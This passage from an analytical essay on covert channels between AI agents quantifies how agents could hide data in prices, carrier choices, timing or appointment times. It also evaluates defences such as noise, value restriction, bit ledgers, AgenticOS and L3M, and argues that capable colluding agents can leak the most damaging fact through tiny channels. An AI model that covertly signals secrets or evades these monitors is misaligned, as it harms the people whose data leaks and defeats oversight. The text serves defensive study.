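For numbers, the nearest counterpart to rewording is random noise. The shop's program would change the cost by a small random amount before delivering the booking. Suppose all 100 values of the cents are equally acceptable, and the program replaces each with one of ten neighbouring values, chosen evenly at random, with 99 and 00 counting as neighbours. The capacity falls from 6.64 bits to

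log₂ 100 − log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

The first term is the most information the delivered cents could carry, and the second is the uncertainty the noise adds. Agents that know about the noise can send all 3.32 bits without error, because they can choose ten of the 100 values whose noisy versions never overlap. Sending a 12-digit account number then takes 12 bookings instead of six.

More noise removes more capacity but makes the cost less accurate.

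| Neighbouring values in the noise | Bits left | Average change in the cents | Largest change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no noise) | 6.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 2.32 | 5 | 10 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 50 |

Each doubling of the noise doubles the average change and removes only one more bit of hidden information. To close the channel, the program has to replace the cents with random ones, which is worth doing only if nobody needs the original cents.

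The changes in the table wrap around from 99 to 00 without changing the whole units. With noise over ten values, a cost of 184.98 can therefore become 184.03, and about one booking in 40 would be wrong by 95 cents or more. Those cases raise the average error from 2.5 cents to 4.8. The program could instead carry the change over into the whole units, so that 184.98 becomes 185.03. This keeps every error to five cents or less but lets slightly more information through, up to 3.45 bits.

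Rounding to the nearest ten cents gives the same protection as adding noise. Both leave ten possible values, or 3.32 bits, and change the amount by 2.5 cents on average and five cents at most. Noise is more effective only against agents that haven't adapted to it. A receiver that expects exact cents would read one value in ten correctly until it learned to ignore differences that the noise could have caused.

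Noise is useless for an account number, where every digit matters, and awkward for a value from a fixed list. The program could swap the two vans in one booking out of ten, which would reduce the capacity of that choice from 1 bit to 0.53, but a tenth of the bookings would then get the wrong van if the difference matters. If the program has been told that either van will do, it can break the tie at random every time, which closes the channel completely.

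## Limiting how many bits can leak

Adding random noise to the cents or shortening the list of carriers reduces a channel's capacity but doesn't close it. Lampson's rules for closing channels could mean slowing a program down or making it do pointless work, and he conceded that the overhead may be high. For a customer who can accept some leakage, he suggested limiting the capacity of the remaining channels, which adds less overhead.

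### The thresholds of 1985

The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985) set out how the department would rate computers that handled classified data. It includes a short guideline with figures for how fast a covert channel may run.

| Rate of the channel | What the guideline says | Reason given | Time to leak a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | High | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed | Less than 1.3 seconds |
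| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Slowing such channels further could be very costly | More than 2 minutes |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit its use, where possible | Auditing need not slow the system down | Less than 22 minutes |

The department thought it inappropriate to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device displayed it. At the lower end, it accepted that slow channels are deeply ingrained in the design of such systems, and that measures against them often slow the machine down for legitimate users. The audit rule was a compromise for channels too expensive to remove, because administrators could at least detect a serious leak and deal with it. None of these reasons concerned the harm a leak would do.

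A limit of one bit per second still allows 86,400 bits a day, enough for 675 128-bit encryption keys. Such a limit is more useful for protecting a large archive of documents than a password.

Limits in bits per second also work badly for agents, because agents send few messages, each with many choices. If the furniture shop makes 100 bookings a day at 40.4 bits each, its agent can leak 4,040 bits a day, or 0.05 bits per second. Under the 1985 guideline, a channel that slow doesn't need auditing, but it can leak 31 keys a day. A limit for agents has to count the bits each message can leak and add them up.

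### Fewer messages and fewer values

The simplest way to reduce the total is to send fewer messages. An agent that must state its offer once has fewer chances to signal than one that haggles for ten rounds. Combining messages helps less. If the shop sent its 100 daily bookings as a single list, each booking would still contain free choices, and the order of the list could carry another 525 bits unless a program sorted it.

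A defender can also allow fewer values. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this to the boundary between a language model and the software it controls. For an ordinary script, an analyser can work out which outputs are possible, and the base-2 logarithm of their number is the maximum leak in bits. This analysis isn't useful for a language model's outputs, so the paper proposes a checkpoint after the model to refuse any output outside a declared set. The size of that set then limits what each message can leak, even if an attacker controls the model. If the receiver can see a refusal, it counts as one more value, so a choice among four carriers can leak up to 2.32 bits instead of 2.

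Halving the number of options removes only one bit of capacity. Cutting 16 delivery slots to four reduces the capacity from 4 bits to 2, but the customer loses three quarters of the slots. How much users lose from a smaller set of values depends on whether they wanted the ones that were removed.

### Fixed sizes and timing

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that openly accepts some leakage. An agent cannot open a network connection or a file by itself. It submits a structured request, and trusted software checks the request against a declaration of what the task needs and then carries it out. The design is conceptual, and the paper reports no measurements.

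They list four channels that remain. An agent can vary the time between requests, the length of its outputs, whether it makes a request at all, and which of several legitimate summaries, phrasings or orderings it sends. The system would release requests in fixed time windows to limit the timing channel, and send outputs in fixed-size blocks, padding the last one, to limit the length channel. For sensitive work, it would require fixed schemas, lists of permitted values or templates, and it would limit the rate of any channel that was left. They say the aim is to reduce a fast channel that is hard to audit to a slow one that an operator can model and monitor.

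They don't say how slow is slow enough, which matters for the third channel on their list. If the windows last ten minutes and the agent can decide in each one whether to make a request, it can send up to 144 bits a day, enough to leak a key in less than 22 hours. Dummy requests in the empty windows would hide the pattern from an outsider watching the network, but not from the delivery company, which has to know which bookings are real.

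Metere measured timing in his filter for outgoing messages. Rounding sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the timing channel. Releasing messages at a constant rate removed the channel but made people wait, so he left that setting off by default.

### A budget of hidden bits

Metere's filter also keeps a ledger for each destination, with a balance of bits that refills at a steady rate. A scanner estimates how many hidden bits each message might contain, and the filter subtracts them from the destination's balance. When the balance reaches zero, the filter delays or cancels further suspicious messages if the operator has turned on enforcement.

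The estimates are deliberately too high. A legitimate attachment or a random reference number can look like hidden data, and the ledger then counts it as leaked. Metere considers overestimating the safer error, though it could stop the shop's bookings.

For structured messages, the scanner could instead undercount the leaked bits. It looks for text that resembles encoded data, such as long strings of random characters, and a carrier's name does not look like that. A ledger for the shop would have to count free choices instead and record 2 bits for every booking with four equally good carriers, whether or not anyone is signalling.

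A balance that refills limits how fast bits leak, but not how many leak in total. With a starting balance of 40 bits and a refill of 10 bits a day, a sender can leak a 128-bit key in nine days and 340 bits in a month. If the secret stays valuable for years, the defender needs either a balance that never refills or a way to change the secret before the sender finishes leaking it. Changing the secret is easy for an encryption key but impossible for a medical history.

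### How small leaks add up

The table compares three secrets at the three capacities calculated earlier for a furniture booking: with no defence, after canonicalisation, and after also removing the note. The database has 10,000 customers with 400 bits of data each.

| Secret | Bits | Messages at 40.4 bits | Messages at 7 bits | Messages at 2 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One yes-or-no fact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
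| Encryption key | 128 | 4 | 19 | 64 |
| Customer database | 4,000,000 | 99,010 | 571,429 | 2,000,000 |

At 100 bookings a day, the defences increase the time needed to leak the database from under three years to almost 55 years. They delay the leak of the key by less than a day and do not delay the leak of the single fact.

These figures assume one sender and one running total. A defender who keeps separate totals can badly underestimate the leak. If eight agents know the same 128-bit key and each has a limit of 16 bits, each can send a different part, and together they leak the whole key without any of them exceeding its limit. The same thing happens if one agent's limit resets in each of eight sessions, or if each of eight fields has its own limit. Metere's ledger keeps a separate total for each destination, so two receivers who combine what they receive have twice the limit. The total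 has to cover every agent that knows the secret, every session, every field and every receiver that might cooperate, along with timing and the choice of whether to send anything.

Limiting leaks is harder when agents can start other agents. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at Amazon in which an agent lends part of its budget to each agent it creates. They prove that a family of agents cannot spend more than the root agent's budget. The proof covers a single round of lending, and they say that later loans and repayments need further work. Applying the same rule to hidden bits instead of spending would stop a sender from gaining capacity by creating helpers.

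### Why a limit on bits may not limit harm

Even a budget that counts everything treats all bits as equally dangerous. Schroeder de Witt argues that this is the weak point of Lampson's fallback once the sender and receiver are capable agents. He calls the difficulty the strategic confinement problem. It rests on four premises:

1. Some capacity remains. A defender can reduce leakage, but cannot bring it to zero while the service stays useful.
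2. Some facts in the confidential data are short but very damaging, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan.
3. Capable agents can work out which facts these are.
4. Shared expectations settle which of those facts the sender is reporting. The message does not have to name the subject, so it can use all its capacity for the answer.

The sender can use a tiny channel to leak the most damaging fact in the file, so limiting the channel to a few bits may not keep the harm small.

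Limiting a leak to one bit may not protect the person the data describes. Suppose a clinic's agent is arranging a medical examination with a life insurer's agent, and a morning or an afternoon appointment would suit everyone equally well. The patient's file contains 80,000 bits, and the clinic has limited the leak to one. If the clinic's agent picks the afternoon for patients with a certain diagnosis, and the insurer's agent understands this, the insurer can refuse cover just as it could without the limit, even though the other 79,999 bits stay private.

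A monitor would have trouble detecting this sender. Ghanem points out that a sender can become harder to detect only by sending less. This sender needs to send almost nothing. If the clinic normally offers mornings and afternoons equally often, one afternoon appointment is not evidence of a hidden message.

For the customer database, a limit on bits does limit the harm, as long as the harm is spread evenly across the records. Suppose each stolen record costs the shop $10 in compensation, so that losing all 10,000 would cost $100,000. A total limit of 4,000 bits lets out ten complete records and holds the loss to $100.

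That conclusion depends on what the thief wants. If one customer in ten is behind on payments, each customer's status contains 0.47 bits, so the same 4,000 bits could reveal the payment status of about 8,500 customers. A competitor looking for reliable customers might prefer that list to ten complete records. Before relying on a limit, a defender has to work out the most damaging use of those bits, which can't be determined from the size of the database.

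### When a limit does bound harm

Schroeder de Witt accepts that limits on capacity remain true as statements about information. He says that they also support a conclusion about harm if the defender can establish at least one of three conditions:

- The sender is not strategic, meaning that it does not choose what to leak according to the consequences.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared expectations they would need to settle on a damaging fact.
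- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact available.

He treats the first as nearly automatic for an ordinary program, on the grounds that such a program is no more likely to leak a credit score than a random fragment of the file. This is too generous, because a programmer can decide in advance to leak the score. Lampson's service, for example, could have contained a line of code that put the customer's credit score into the bill. Unlike an ordinary program, an agent can choose the fact on the spot, in a file its maker has never seen.

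The second condition is hard to verify. An overseer could pose as the receiver and see whether the sender tries to signal, but Schroeder de Witt notes that this stops working once agents can authenticate each other's messages.

The third is a matter of arithmetic, but it promises less than it seems to. Suppose that for patients referred to this clinic the diagnosis is as likely as not, so it contains one bit. The clinic has a program that switches the appointment in one case out of ten, which reduces the capacity to 0.53 bits. The condition is now met, yet the insurer's agent can still be right 90% of the time. A capacity below the entropy only guarantees that the receiver will sometimes be wrong. To be sure of holding its accuracy to 55%, the clinic would have to reduce the capacity to

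1 − H(0.45) = 0.007 bits.

Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt does ask for this stronger version, in which the channel carries almost no information about the damaging fact. He says this amounts to removing the channel when the sender is strategic.

But his first premise does not hold for every task. If the clinic's own program found the free times and broke the tie without using the diagnosis, the channel would close and nobody would lose anything. He grants that Lampson's purchase order does the same for a bill. His argument applies where the customer is paying for the agent's judgement.

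### Does the argument assume a ready-made code?

A sceptic could object that the one-bit leak only looks small because the agents have agreed on everything else beforehand. Schroeder de Witt considers a version of this objection, that his mechanism is just compression with shared expectations as the codebook. He agrees in one sense, and acknowledges that the older theory already let senders use any code and that researchers have long measured leaks by their usefulness to an attacker. He considers his mechanism new because the agents themselves decide which fact is worth using the capacity to send.

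This answers the theoretical point but leaves the practical one open. The clinic's agent and the insurer's agent have to agree that the appointment time signals the diagnosis, and that an afternoon appointment means yes. If they agree only on the first, the insurer's agent may read every answer backwards. In the games run by Dineen and colleagues, which bear on the second kind of agreement, some pairs of agents agreed from the start, and others were at chance until they had feedback. The games don't test the first kind, because the experimenters fixed four secrets and four matching actions in advance. Schroeder de Witt claims only that the evidence makes shared expectations plausible, and calls some of it preliminary.

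How much this objection matters depends on the purpose. An insurer of AI systems who wants to estimate losses needs to know how often two agents would arrive at the same fact, and no experiment described so far has measured this. A clinic that wants a guarantee doesn't need that number, because a guarantee fails if the agents might succeed even once. The objection is also weaker when somebody has planted the code. Metere assumes an attacker who has taken over the sending agent and has a partner watching the messages. The attacker and the partner can agree on what an afternoon appointment means long before the clinic's limit applies.

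### What limits still protect

Capacity limits are still useful for secrets that are worthless when only partly known. If 40 bits of a 128-bit key leak, 2⁸⁸ possibilities remain, and a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need almost ten million years to try them all. If 88 bits leak, the same machine needs about one second. A leakage budget for a key therefore has to be far below the key's length, but a budget that low protects the key however clever the agents are.

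*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) offers some experimental support. In its system, a small model on the user's side reads private text, and a model in the cloud helps with the answer. A ledger limits how much more each answer may disclose than a public reference would. Without a limit, the system revealed a secret code planted in the private text on 46 of 48 extraction questions. With a limit of 16 nats (23 bits) per answer, it never did. Two thirds of the answers used no more than 16 nats even without the limit, so the limit hardly affected their quality. The ledger counted an average of 52 to 72 nats for step-by-step answers to maths problems, so the same limit would probably hurt those more.

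With 48 questions, a true failure rate of up to 6% could have gone unnoticed. The test also looked for the code itself in the answers, so it could miss a code that a sender deliberately split across several answers. At 23 bits each, six answers can hold a 128-bit key.

### Limiting what the receiver can do

Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers should limit outcomes as well as messages. Designers would ask which actions the agents could still coordinate with the remaining capacity, and how bad the worst of these could be.

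A spending limit is the simplest case. Suppose a bank's agent knows whether a company is about to be taken over and can send one bit to an agent that trades shares. If the trading agent may buy at most $10,000 of any one company's shares, and the takeover raises the price by 30%, the tip is worth $3,000. A longer message would not make that purchase worth any more. But 50 such tips would be worth $150,000, so the operator also needs to limit total trading.

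For actions that have no natural price, both agent systems described above add a second judgement. Zhao and colleagues require a person to approve serious steps, such as transferring money or deploying new software. In L3M, an agent may act freely where the system can undo the result or has limited the agent's reach in advance. Otherwise, the agent must discuss the step with a reviewing model that has no tools, and a person decides if the agent and reviewer find no safer way. Approval helps less when the harmful action looks normal. An insurer's employee who sees a refusal with a plausible reason may sign it without learning about the appointment.

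Removing the receiver's free choices is more effective. If a fixed formula decides who gets cover, using only what the applicant has declared, the insurer's agent has no decision in which it could use the diagnosis. This applies the approach of Lampson's purchase order to the receiver instead of the sender, and it has the same drawback, since the insurer may be using an agent because it has no such formula.

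A clinic can't impose any of this on an insurer, because it doesn't own the insurer's agent or records. But it can keep the diagnosis from its own scheduling agent, which probably doesn't need it to find a free appointment. L3M generalises this into a rule that no process that can read private data may also send it out. The rule is hard to follow when the message depends on the secret, for instance if patients with this diagnosis need a longer examination.

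Some harm also happens as soon as the receiver learns the fact, whatever it does next. A patient may mind that an insurer knows the diagnosis even if the policy stays the same. The insurer's agent could also store the fact and use it later in a decision that nobody has thought to restrict. Eisenach and colleagues' system can restore an edited file from its records, but they note that it cannot take back a request already sent to the web.
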